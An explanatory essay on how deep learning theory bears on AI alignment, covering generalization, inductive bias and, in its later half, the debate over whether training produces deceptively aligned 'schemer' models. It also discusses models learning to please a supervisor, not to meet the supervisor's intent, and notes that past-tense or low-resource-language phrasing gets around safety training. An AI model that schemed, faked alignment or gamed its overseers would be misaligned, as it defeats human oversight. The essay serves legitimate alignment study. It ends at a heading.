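# Deep Learning Theory and AI Alignment: What It Contributes and Who Should Work on It

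## What deep learning theory is, and why its place in alignment is disputed

Deep learning theory is the attempt to explain mathematically how neural networks train, what they come to represent, and how they behave on inputs that were not in their training data. Neural networks underlie current AI systems, including large language models. AI alignment is the problem of getting such systems to pursue what people actually want. Alignment researchers disagree about how much a theory of deep learning would help them and whether they should be the ones to build it.

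### A network that judges mangoes

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) adapts a textbook example that illustrates the basic ideas. A shopper wants to predict whether a mango is good using only its color (from 0, dark green, to 1, dark brown) and its softness (from 0, rock hard, to 1, mushy). Suppose the shopper has already tasted 100 mangoes and recorded the color and softness of each, with a label of 1 for good or 0 for bad. These records are the training data.

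A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A tiny network for scoring mangoes might pass color and softness to three intermediate units. Each unit multiplies the two inputs by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. An output unit forms a weighted sum of the three results, adds another constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Including the constants, this network has 13 adjustable numbers. Large language models have a more complex layout and many billions of weights.

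The weights start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. The loss measures how bad the scores are, for instance by the average squared difference between score and label over the 100 mangoes. Gradient descent lowers the loss in steps. At each step, the training program calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly, then moves each weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

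$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ for the list of slopes, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight's next value is 0.48. In practice, the program usually estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

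A low loss on the 100 mangoes is of little use in itself, since the shopper already knows how those taste. So the shopper keeps back some further tasted mangoes as test data and never adjusts the weights on them. The generalization gap is the distance between the two kinds of error:

$$\left| L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h) \right|$$

where $h$ is the trained network, $L_S(h)$ the share of training mangoes it gets wrong, and $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$ the probability that it gets a new mango wrong. The classical theory assumes that the new mango comes from the same source as the old ones.

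That assumption can fail, and alignment researchers worry about what happens then. If every good mango in the sample was both brown and soft, a network that relies on color and one that relies on softness would fit the sample equally well, but they would give different answers about a variety that stays green when ripe. Which rule the network learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to pick some solutions over others that fit the data just as well. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's more general warning from 1960 that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." Developers choose a neural network's data and loss but don't write down its purpose, so whatever purpose it has comes out of training.

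### How the theorists' question changed

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the earliest theoretical work studied what the simple artificial neurons of the mid-twentieth century could represent. For example, a model that can only draw one straight line across a plot of color against softness can't separate good mangoes in the middle from bad ones at both extremes.

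Once simple learning systems began to work in practice, theorists used statistics to study when success on a finite sample carries over to new cases. The central answer goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971 and depends on capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a class of models can fit any sample. Straight lines have low capacity, quadratic curves have more, and the class of all polynomial curves has infinite capacity. The number of parameters is a poor measure of capacity, since the sine curves $\sin \alpha x$ have a single parameter and infinite capacity. The theorem is that a large enough sample guarantees, with high probability, a small generalization gap for every model in the class at once, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the capacity is finite. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller.

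This led to the practical advice to use either a simple class of models or a rich one with a penalty on complexity (regularization), because a model can miss real patterns if its class is too simple and pick up noise if it is too rich.

Deep networks did not fit the advice. They often have far more weights than training examples and can match their training data perfectly, yet they still do well on new data. The classical account might still hold if gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could represent. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, and replaced the labels of the training images with random ones. The networks memorized the random labels with unchanged training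 settings and only a modest increase in training time, even though no pattern connected the images to their labels.

| Network (regularization off) | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three layers of 512 units | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
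| One layer of 512 units | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing gets 10 percent accuracy on this task. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, a network trained on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories reached 95.20 percent training accuracy.

The networks trained on random labels had near-zero training error, but their true error was bound to be high because no one can predict random labels. If gradient descent could reach only a simple set of functions, the two errors would have stayed close together. The set it can reach is therefore rich enough to memorize the data, and a capacity bound that covers the whole set gives no useful guarantee for the networks that do well on true labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ examples of $d$ measurements each, so 100 mangoes with two measurements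 each require only 202 weights.

Regularization could not fill the hole either. It raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75 to 89.05 percent, which is a real gain but leaves most of the performance unexplained, and several of the networks could still fit random labels with a regularizer switched on. (AlexNet could not.)

Theorists have since moved on to how training arrives at one of the many functions that fit the data. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described "double descent", in which test error falls as models grow, rises until the model is just large enough to fit the data perfectly, and then falls again. A common explanation is that the training method tends to find simple solutions among those that fit perfectly. A version of this has been proved for linear models, where SGD settles on the solution with the smallest weights. Sterkenburg and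 colleagues object that the old theorem linked good generalization to the simplicity of a class of models, while the new explanations rely on the simplicity of one model within the class. They know of no theorem that links this second kind of simplicity to generalization. The puzzle of 2016 has changed, but it is still partly unsolved.

### Theory, science of deep learning and interpretability

People in this debate often use "understanding deep learning" to mean different activities. These activities differ most clearly in what they start from and what they produce.

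Deep learning theory starts from the recipe for a network, which consists of the architecture, the data, the loss, and the learning rule with its starting weights. From this it derives mathematical statements about the training process or the resulting network, ideally with a number that an experiment can check. For example, a theorist would like to calculate the mango network's error on new mangoes before anyone has trained it. Nothing in the recipe is hidden, as Simon and colleagues point out, and an experimenter can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that the parts interact in complicated ways. Simon and colleagues call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics" and model it on physics.

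The wider science of deep learning studies training runs, usually many of them, in which researchers deliberately vary size, data and settings. It looks for regularities that hold across networks, whether or not anyone can derive them. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay about whether alignment methods will carry over to future systems, describes the aim as finding general principles of neural networks empirically.

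Mechanistic interpretability usually studies a network that has finished training. It examines the network's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes as it processes an input. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the work as reverse engineering these into algorithms and concepts that a human can understand. A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives the purpose as evaluating, predicting and controlling behavior. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists conceptual and practical improvements that the field needs before it can deliver many of its benefits.

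Grokking shows how theorists, experimentalists and interpretability researchers divide the work. Some small networks trained on arithmetic tasks first memorize their examples and only much later, sometimes after 100,000 passes through the data, begin to get unseen examples right. A theorist would try to derive the timing of this change from the learning rule and the data. An experimentalist would vary the learning rate and the regularization and record when grokking occurs. An interpretability researcher would examine the network's internals before and after the change to look for the algorithm that replaced the memorized answers.

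Deep learning theory overlaps with interpretability. For example, interpretability researchers found that networks solve certain algebraic tasks with wave-like Fourier features, and theorists then set out to explain why. Simon and colleagues compare theory to physics and interpretability to biology, and add a "psychology" of models that studies their capabilities, personality and goals. Most of what worries alignment researchers is at the level of psychology, which is some distance from theory.

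### Hobbhahn's 2022 agenda

Marius Hobbhahn, who has since moved to the AI safety organization Apollo Research, made the best-developed early proposal that alignment researchers should take up this work. His October 2022 post *Science of Deep Learning* summarizes a longer working document, *Marius' alignment agenda*. He thought that much of the danger from advanced AI lay in deceptive alignment, a hypothesized case in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. He argued that this and most other alignment problems would be easier to solve if people understood the systems and the process that creates them.

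Hobbhahn's method is a loop. Researchers pick a phenomenon, such as large language models being able to add two-digit numbers when smaller ones cannot. They retrain networks under different conditions to see when the ability appears, then look inside for the parts responsible. From this they form a hypothesis, test it against rival explanations and difficult cases, and revise it until they are confident. They then use it to make a bolder claim about other cases and test that too. The hypothesis need not be mathematical, but two people must be able to agree on an experiment that would count for or against it. In the long run, Hobbhahn wanted the loop to be fast enough for one person with automated tools to understand an important component of a network in under 24 hours.

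He proposed four tests of whether understanding had really grown:

- Can researchers predict before training, from size, settings, data and computing power alone, whether a network will learn a given property?
- Can they tell whether it has learned, say, two-digit addition by looking at its circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a computation), before they run a benchmark?
- Can they find the part of a network responsible for a task with a tiny budget, such as ten prompts?
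- Can they explain a particular behavior mechanistically within a fixed time, for example by finding the circuit for cars in 60 minutes?

Prediction before training is the business of deep learning theory. The other tests need a trained network to look into, and fall to interpretability.

The projects on Hobbhahn's list have the same mixture. One concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model toward answers people prefer. With about 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, this method had made a model of 1.3 billion weights outperform one of 175 billion trained without it, and he wanted to know what so little data changes inside the network. Other projects cover grokking, the inductive biases of transformers (the architecture behind language models), and ways to measure interpretability and scale it up. The results were meant to inform audits of AI systems before release.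 He conceded that better understanding can also make AI more powerful, but judged that on balance it favors alignment. He expected to keep some findings private.

Hobbhahn gives "general deep learning theory" only a short, unfinished entry. He writes that academics may already have answered some of its questions, so the area might not be neglected enough. He later added a note that he now follows a more specific agenda and that readers should not assume he still endorses every claim.

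### The positions

One view is that alignment needs a much better account of how networks learn, and that alignment researchers should help build it. Hobbhahn's agenda exemplifies this view. Its supporters want to know what a training process will produce before they have to trust the result, and they expect people focused on safety to choose different questions from people who want better performance. Many would accept well-tested regularities instead of theorems.

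Others expect academic machine learning researchers to do the work anyway. Their objection is about neglectedness, which means how little work a problem would get if the person deciding did not work on it. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, makes a similar argument about AI safety as a whole. According to one commenter's summary, the movement has few safety researchers compared with even a single academic subfield, ordinary AI research overlaps with short-term safety work, which overlaps with long-term safety work, and academia may eventually contribute far more than the movement. Someone who accepts this argument can think deep learning theory is valuable and still advise an alignment researcher to work on something else.

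Others doubt that deep learning theory is useful enough for anyone concerned with safety to prioritise it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical". The remark was aimed at one group's mathematical approach to alignment, but it is easy to extend to theories of training. A commenter on *Science of Deep Learning* ranked the whole field among the least impactful that people interested in alignment could choose. Some sceptics also think the theory will come too late, because AI systems will be able to work it out before humans do.

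## Why alignment depends on how networks generalize

The case for using deep learning theory in alignment rests on an argument about what training data leave open. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training data fix a model's behavior on only a few of the inputs it could receive.
2. Many functions (complete rules that assign an output to every possible input) fit those data equally well and disagree elsewhere.
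3. The inductive bias of the architecture and training method selects the function that the model learns.
4. Deployment brings inputs that were not in the training data.
5. So whether a deployed model does what people want depends partly on inductive bias.

Arithmetic supports the first premise. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) can receive about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, but training sets hold only trillions of tokens. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but sensible prompts of ordinary length still far outnumber those a training set could contain.

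The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, puts the conclusion more strongly. *Learning Theory*, its list of research problems, says that inductive biases "rather than the empirical loss" govern how a model acts once it is in use. It lists the architecture, the optimizer, the order of the data and how text is split into tokens among the sources of bias. "Govern" seems too strong, because a low loss rules out functions that don't fit the data. AISI also points out in the same document that a network can generalize perfectly from a wrong objective, which is why the conclusion above says "partly".

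### An example with seven bits

Consider inputs made of seven bits, such as 0110101. There are $2^7 = 128$ of them. A function that answers 0 or 1 to each input is just a list of 128 answers, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions. Now suppose a teacher reveals the right answers for 64 inputs. These settle 64 entries in the list and leave the other 64 free, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is

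$$2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}.$$

For any unlabeled input, half of these functions output 0 and half output 1, so one picked at random will get 50 percent of the unlabeled inputs right on average. Only about one in 220 billion gets at least 90 percent of them right.

Neural networks do much better than this when the right answers follow a simple pattern. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the reason in untrained networks. They gave a small network random weights, recorded which of the $2^{128}$ possible functions it computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up repeatedly, and these were simple in the sense that a compression program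 could greatly shorten their lists of answers.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) also varied the network's bias toward simple functions, which weakens when the starting weights have a wider spread. They trained a strongly biased version and a weakly biased one on the same 64 inputs until each made no errors, then tested both on the other 64. The weakly biased version did significantly worse on the new inputs when the target function was simple. When the target was very complex, both did poorly.

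The weakly biased version still gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability. This bias toward simplicity was not enough because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Unless the probability of each function falls about as fast, the complex functions together are more probable than the simple ones.

This is good evidence for the third premise, since the results on new inputs changed with the starting weights while the data and the architecture stayed the same. It also shows that a bias helps only when it suits the target. A known theorem implies that both networks and the random pick do equally badly when averaged over all possible targets. But the setting is tiny, and Mingard and colleagues expect that large language models owe much of their success to biases other than simplicity.

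### Two rules that fit the same training

In alignment, the new inputs may differ systematically from the training inputs. Suppose developers train a coding model by rewarding every program that a supervisor accepts, and the supervisor catches every bug. A model that learned to do what the supervisor wants would write the same programs in training, and earn the same rewards, as one that learned to do what the supervisor approves. After release, users ask for programs that are too long for anyone to check. The first model will still try to write programs that work, whereas the second will write programs that look right.

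We can model this with seven-bit inputs whose last bit is 1 when the supervisor can check the result. The training set is the 64 inputs that end in 1, so no training example shows what to do when the last bit is 0. Held-out test cases don't help if they also end in 1, and labels for inputs that end in 0 are hard to get because the supervisor can't tell which answers are right. The problem gets worse if the supervisor lets some bugs through during training, because the approval rule then fits the rewards better than the intended rule does.

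*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a general way to construct such cases. For any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding at deployment, a response can be defined as "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds or dangerous when it doesn't. Training on safe responses can then be described equally well as training on saferous responses.

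A network with a preference for simplicity would probably never learn a contrived rule like "saferous", or most other made-up conditions. That preference offers less protection against a rule based on approval, which is natural to learn and is what the reward actually measures. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems most likely rely on superficial features, and that these solutions can succeed on held-out test data and then fail on somewhat different data in deployment. A preference for simplicity might therefore select the wrong rule.

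Most current alignment methods, including training on human preferences, work by changing the data that a network learns from. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines what the network does with new inputs. *You Are What You Eat* argues that alignment requires a deep understanding of this whole chain, because two networks can perform equally well in training and still compute their answers differently.

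The paper also argues that even if aligned behavior were the unique best fit to the data, training might settle on a simpler rule that fits slightly worse. Human values involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions, so a rule that follows them only most of the time could be much simpler to represent. This part of the argument comes from a Bayesian theory of learning. The hypothesis that it also applies to gradient descent has some support from experiments on small models.

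### What a theory would be used for

With a good theory of inductive bias, developers could forecast failures before training, choose data and settings that prevent them, or justify trust in tests of a finished model. These uses require different things of the theory.

AISI hopes for forecasts of when a model is likely to develop scheming tendencies, or of which learning-rate schedule would push it toward harmful behavior. A developer could then step in before the model does any harm and the money is spent. Today's best forecasts are of the loss. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that AI companies plan training runs with scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate the loss to model size and computing power. Some researchers have extended such forecasts to benchmarks, but they rarely predict other model behavior before training. *Predicting how model propensities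 generalize out of distribution* (2026) adds that the way models generalize has repeatedly surprised researchers, whose predictions rely on heuristics from earlier experiments.

Prevention is usually harder than forecasting because the developer has to reason backward from the desired behavior to the training recipe. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should depict women in each profession as often as they appear in official employment statistics. Matching the training images to those statistics doesn't achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues say no current training method does. If developers can't yet control a single percentage, they are far from being able to specify "do what the supervisor wants". But prevention sometimes requires only a comparison. Knowing which of two datasets makes deception less likely is useful even if the developer doesn't know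 how likely deception is.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, offer a theory for testing a finished model. They represent the intended behavior by a large population of requirements, each with its own measure of loss, its own source of test cases, and a threshold for acceptable loss. Developers train on some requirements and test on others drawn at random from the same population. The score for each requirement is zero if the model meets the threshold, and otherwise the square of the excess loss. The difference between the average score on the whole population and the average score on the training requirements measures how far success in training overstates success in general. With losses between 0 and 1, estimating this gap to within $\epsilon = 0.1$ with 95 percent confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) takes

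$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8 \ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \right\rceil = 3{,}506$$

fresh requirements with ten test cases each, plus an equal number of new cases for the training requirements.

This guarantee holds for any model, however it was trained, so it does not require a theory of inductive bias. But it holds only if the requirements that matter in deployment come from the population that the testers sampled. If all the sampled requirements concern programs that a supervisor can check, the guarantee does not cover programs that no one can check. The model must also stay fixed, so developers who retrain on the failures need new requirements for the next test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture people's intentions and when learning will generalize to unseen requirements. An account of inductive bias could help answer the second question.

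### Whether testing and retraining could replace theory

Developers already deal with bad generalization without much theory. They test a model in as many situations as they can think of, add the failures to the training data, and train again. This approach has a good record. *You Are What You Eat* concedes that machine learning reached its present abilities with essentially no theory of how structure relates to generalization, and that fine-tuning is surprisingly effective at turning text predictors into assistants. Each round also widens the range of inputs the training data cover.

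The underdetermination argument shows that the data don't exclude a bad rule, but not that a bad rule is likely. The same argument applies to every skill that a network learns, and networks still generalize well at many of them.

Still, testing and retraining leave many weaknesses in place. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that further training on harmless data can undo safety training, and that users can get around it by phrasing a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. They blame the habit of fixing models after training instead of asking how the bad behavior arose. But experiments revealed these weaknesses, and developers can respond by adding past-tense requests to the training data. AISI acknowledges that most current explanations of such failures were devised afterward and could not have predicted them. For now, the alternative to testing and retraining,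 which work fairly well, is a predictive theory that mostly doesn't exist yet.

Both sides can find support in the history of engineering. *You Are What You Eat* describes how steam engines began with practical tinkering, and how a theory of heat became necessary for safety after engines at extreme pressures and temperatures caused fatal accidents. Biderman and colleagues mention that the Wright brothers worked from wind-tunnel measurements of lift and drag, and that a full theory of flight came later. The Wright brothers' example suggests that careful measurement can achieve a lot before there is a theory. The steam engine is a good argument for developing theory early only if AI developers won't be able to learn from accidents as engineers did.

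Adding failures to the training data doesn't work for the program that no one can check, because developers have to recognize a failure before they can add it. It also doesn't work for a deceptively aligned model, which would behave well in tests to serve a different goal. In these cases, developers need a way to infer what they can't observe from what they can. A theory of inductive bias might provide one, but interpretability or better methods of supervision might too. The argument for understanding generalization therefore isn't automatically an argument for theory.

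### Averages and rare catastrophes

A low average loss can hide the errors that matter most for safety. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a self-driving network that learns to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, people drift a little to the left or right, so the network can always reduce its loss by predicting the drift better. At a rare hazard, it might give a 50 percent probability to hitting the obstacle and 50 percent to going around it. If the human driver goes around, the usual logarithmic loss at that moment is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose hazards make up one moment in 100,000. The average loss then rises by only 0.000007. An improvement of 0.001 on ordinary roads is more than a hundred times larger, so the more dangerous network gets the better score.

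Their remedy is to give hazards a separate requirement with its own threshold, so that good driving elsewhere can't make up for a failure. This works for hazards that someone has thought of. But the guarantee is still about an average, which is now taken over requirements. An error of 0.1 in the estimated gap is as large as complete failure on one in ten of the requirements that tolerate no loss. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements.

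AISI describes a similar limit on methods for supervising AI systems that are hard for people to judge. Some of these methods come with proofs that a property such as honesty holds in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in a million, a system that takes ten million actions a day should be expected to fail about ten times a day. An attacker can also search for these failures.

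Even an accurate theory of average error can't solve this problem. A theory that predicts which rule a network learns might do better, because the rule also determines what the network does in rare cases. If developers knew that their coding model had learned to do whatever its supervisor approves of, they would know where to expect trouble before it happened. AISI says it knows of no prior work on bounding the greatest harm that an attacker could cause.

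### Whether the findings would apply to future systems

Alignment researchers also need their findings to hold for systems that don't exist yet. In *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, the forum writer NickGabs argues that general regularities of neural networks are more likely to carry over to such systems than techniques found by trial and error. The essay compares the science of deep learning with agent foundations, research into how agents in general should reason and choose, with few assumptions about how they are built. Much of the research in agent foundations is a response to the worry that methods such as training on human feedback will suddenly fail as AI becomes more capable. NickGabs considers such a failure relatively unlikely but worth preparing for.

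NickGabs sees a trade-off between tractability and robustness. The more researchers assume about future systems, the more they can show about them, but the more likely some assumption is false. Trial and error on current models risks assuming that future systems will resemble the language models of 2023. Much of agent foundations assumed only that future systems would maximize expected utility. NickGabs thinks this work helped frame the alignment problem but made little progress on solving it. The science of deep learning makes an intermediate assumption, that future systems will be neural networks trained by gradient descent.

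One hypothesis from the science of deep learning is that networks learn many small, separate computations, starting with the most useful. If so, a network is unlikely to leap suddenly late in training by discovering a compact "core of intelligence", since it would have learned something so small and useful early on. NickGabs admits that other researchers dispute findings of this kind, and that this science can't determine which goals an ideal AI should have.

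A commenter objected that human values would have to survive a second transition, from an aligned transformer to a successor it builds. The successor might work quite differently, for example as a hand-coded search program or a network with another learning rule, and regularities of gradient descent might not apply to it. This is a fair objection, but if the transformer is aligned, it could help people make its successor safe, so a theory that covers only gradient-trained networks would still be valuable.

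Changes to training that still use gradient descent could cause trouble sooner. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect the data it learns from next, whereas the seven-bit experiments and the guarantee for testing requirements both assume a fixed source of cases. Some systems also continue to learn after release, and AISI warns that safety guarantees from the original training are moot if they no longer hold after a week of use. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that current alignment training also assumes good behavior will persist when developers connect a model to a scaffold, the software that lets it act as an agent. AISI asks whether theories of ordinary training can be extended to reinforcement learning and knows of no prior work on the question.

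## The dispute over whether training favors deceptive models

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. If it is capable enough, it earns the same rewards as an honest model, so whether training produces the deceptive model or the honest one depends on inductive bias.

Researchers' estimates of the risk differ widely. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) argued that deception is the default outcome of machine learning. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) put the probability at about 25 percent for a model somewhat above human level that pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) put the chance of such behavior arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Much of the gap comes from different beliefs about inductive bias.

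### The counting and simplicity arguments

Carlsmith calls deceptively aligned models schemers. A schemer has to understand that it is in training, care about something beyond the current training episode, and expect that doing well now will bring more power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. To earn high rewards without scheming, the model must want the coins, something that closely tracks them in training, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time, because any of these goals would give it a reason to collect coins for now. Far more goals therefore lead to high rewards with scheming than without it. According to the "strict" counting argument, this means training will probably produce a schemer, other things equal.

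Carlsmith doubts this last step because it assumes training is equally likely to produce each model. A person who prefers Mexican food may still choose it in a neighborhood with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith also imagines $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps can cancel that advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million. But both models earn the same reward, so the gradient steps help only if something else in training favors the honest model, such as its needing less computation.

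Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version of the counting argument persuasive. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good account of why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled.

A further argument, based on simplicity, is that a schemer's goal can be simpler than an honest model's. An honest model's goal has to match what the developers want, which may be complicated, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. If training favors models that need fewer weights to encode their algorithm, it might favor schemers.

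Carlsmith estimates that the saving is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion weights spends at most 1 percent of them on concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes up at most

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^4} = 10^6$$

weights on average, or a millionth of the model. Even this is too generous, because a schemer also has to understand honesty in order to fake it. It saves only whatever extra weights would turn the concept into a goal. Meanwhile, it has to keep working out why it should play along and whether it is safe to stop. Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning costs more than the simpler goal saves, and he considers it a key source of hope.

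### Hubinger's analysis of path dependence

Hubinger considers two accounts of how training works. Under high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each model learned first. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution.

There is some evidence for each picture. Researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT repeatedly on the same data and found that the resulting models sometimes generalized in completely different ways. Repeated runs of reinforcement learning can also range from success to failure. Evidence for low path dependence comes from networks that grok an arithmetic task, which end up with the exact algorithm regardless of what they were doing in the long stretch of training before. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence. In both pictures, he assumes that developers keep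 adding difficult examples until only a model that fully understands what they want can do well.

A game-playing model with an imperfect coin detector illustrates the argument under high path dependence. Early in training, the model pursues whatever sets off the detector. Later it learns more about the world, and eventually about its own training. Gradient descent could perfect the detector before the model learns about its training, in which case the model would pursue the goal its developers intended. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely because improving either the detector or the model's general knowledge brings diminishing returns, so training should improve both together.

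Gradient descent might instead replace the detector with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what the developers want. Hubinger expects this pointer to need many corrections. He compares it to a duckling's rule of following the first thing it sees, which fails if that thing is a human.

Becoming deceptive takes a smaller change. If the model comes to want coin-like things for all future time, it will use its existing planning ability to work out that it should behave as training rewards for now. Its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows. Its rewards then stop depending on its goal, so gradient descent has no signal for correcting that goal.

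Carlsmith takes a similar argument seriously but questions whether gradient descent could turn an honest model into a schemer through small changes that each improve the reward, since a half-formed plan to deceive might not increase the reward at all. He also thinks training may continue to alter a model's goals after it begins to scheme, which would make scheming a poor way to protect them.

Under low path dependence, Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. An honest model's description gets longer as the developers' wishes get more complicated, while a schemer's doesn't, so the schemer eventually has the simpler goal. The schemer is slower because it has to reason its way to good behavior, but Hubinger expects speed to matter little, since developers build bigger models to allow more computation. He also points to double descent, where the smallest networks that fit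 the training data have the worst test performance. This evidence is indirect because the number of weights only roughly indicates how much reasoning a model does.

Hubinger concludes that training favors deception under both pictures. He measures the strength of this bias in bits, where each bit is a factor of two in probability. If the bias is 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, modest changes to training might overcome it. If it is 10,000 bits, developers might have to fundamentally redesign training. He considers the actual number unclear.

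Path dependence still matters for the remedy, because if early training determines the outcome, developers could inspect and correct a model's rough goals before the model has any reason to hide them.

### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope object that the same way of counting would predict that neural networks always overfit, memorizing their training data and failing on anything new. Far more functions overfit than generalize well, because a function that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs.

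Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function picked at random from those that fit the training data would solve only about one in 20,000 new problems. Networks trained on this task do generalize, so training can't be anything like a random pick from these functions.

Networks can also represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by training networks to do badly on held-out data. In one experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, such networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on a test where guessing scores 50 percent. Their weights were close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5 percent.

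Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to all outcomes when there is no reason to favor any. The result depends on how someone divides the outcomes. Dividing models into schemers and non-schemers gives scheming a probability of 50 percent, whereas dividing them by goal gives it nearly 100 percent. They think the hazy argument makes the same mistake. They also doubt that a model has a separate, countable goal. On their view, the model has learned many habits that depend on context, and "goal" is a label people use to summarize the resulting behavior.

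Hubinger replied in the comments on the essay that the overfitting example counts functions when it should count settings of the weights, and more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, argued that the counting and simplicity arguments are the same. For example, suppose a program is a string of 1,000 bits. If a function needs only 100 of them, the other 900 can take any values, so $2^{900}$ strings implement it. A function that needs 110 bits has only $2^{890}$, about a thousandth as many. Counting strings therefore favors simple functions and doesn't predict overfitting. It could still favor schemers if their goals take fewer bits to specify.

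A commenter on the other side brought up CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right edge of the level. The model learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, even though a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes.

Byrnes answered that this kind of fix may not work on a schemer, which would give the right answers on the new examples whatever its goal. He agreed that CoinRun models are far from being able to scheme, and that counting provides negligible evidence if other reasons rule scheming out. His argument also assumes that a powerful AI can plan and deceive well. If so, training must already have produced those abilities, so their rarity among random networks doesn't count against scheming.

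I think Belrose and Pope are right about the strict argument, but their objection doesn't establish that honest models are more probable. Whether they are depends on which kind of simplicity training favors. Hubinger's version measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm, which is close to a theoretical measure called Kolmogorov complexity. Belrose replied elsewhere that she would be "shocked" if the simplicity bias of neural networks had anything to do with that measure. The dispute was still going in May 2026, when the post *counting arguments in ai safety* restated the general form of the argument.

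### Functions and the volume of weights behind them

Choose all of a network's weights at random and see which function it computes. The volume of a function, $V(f)$, is the probability that this procedure produces it. If training amounted to drawing random weights until a network fitted the training data $S$, the probability of ending up with a function $f$ that fits would be

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{V(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits } S} V(g)}.$$

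This is the Bayesian posterior, with volume as the prior probability. An honest function and a deceptive one that behave identically in training both fit $S$, so the data don't change their relative probability.

In an invented example, one honest function has a volume of $10^{-6}$ and 100 deceptive functions have volumes of $10^{-9}$ each. The deceptive functions have a combined volume of $100 \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-7}$, so honesty is ten times more likely, even though counting functions alone would suggest that deception is 100 times more likely. With 1,000 deceptive functions, the odds would be even, and with 10,000, deception would be ten times more likely. The odds depend on both the number of functions and their volumes, and nobody has measured either for honest and deceptive versions of a capable model.

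### Whether training follows volume

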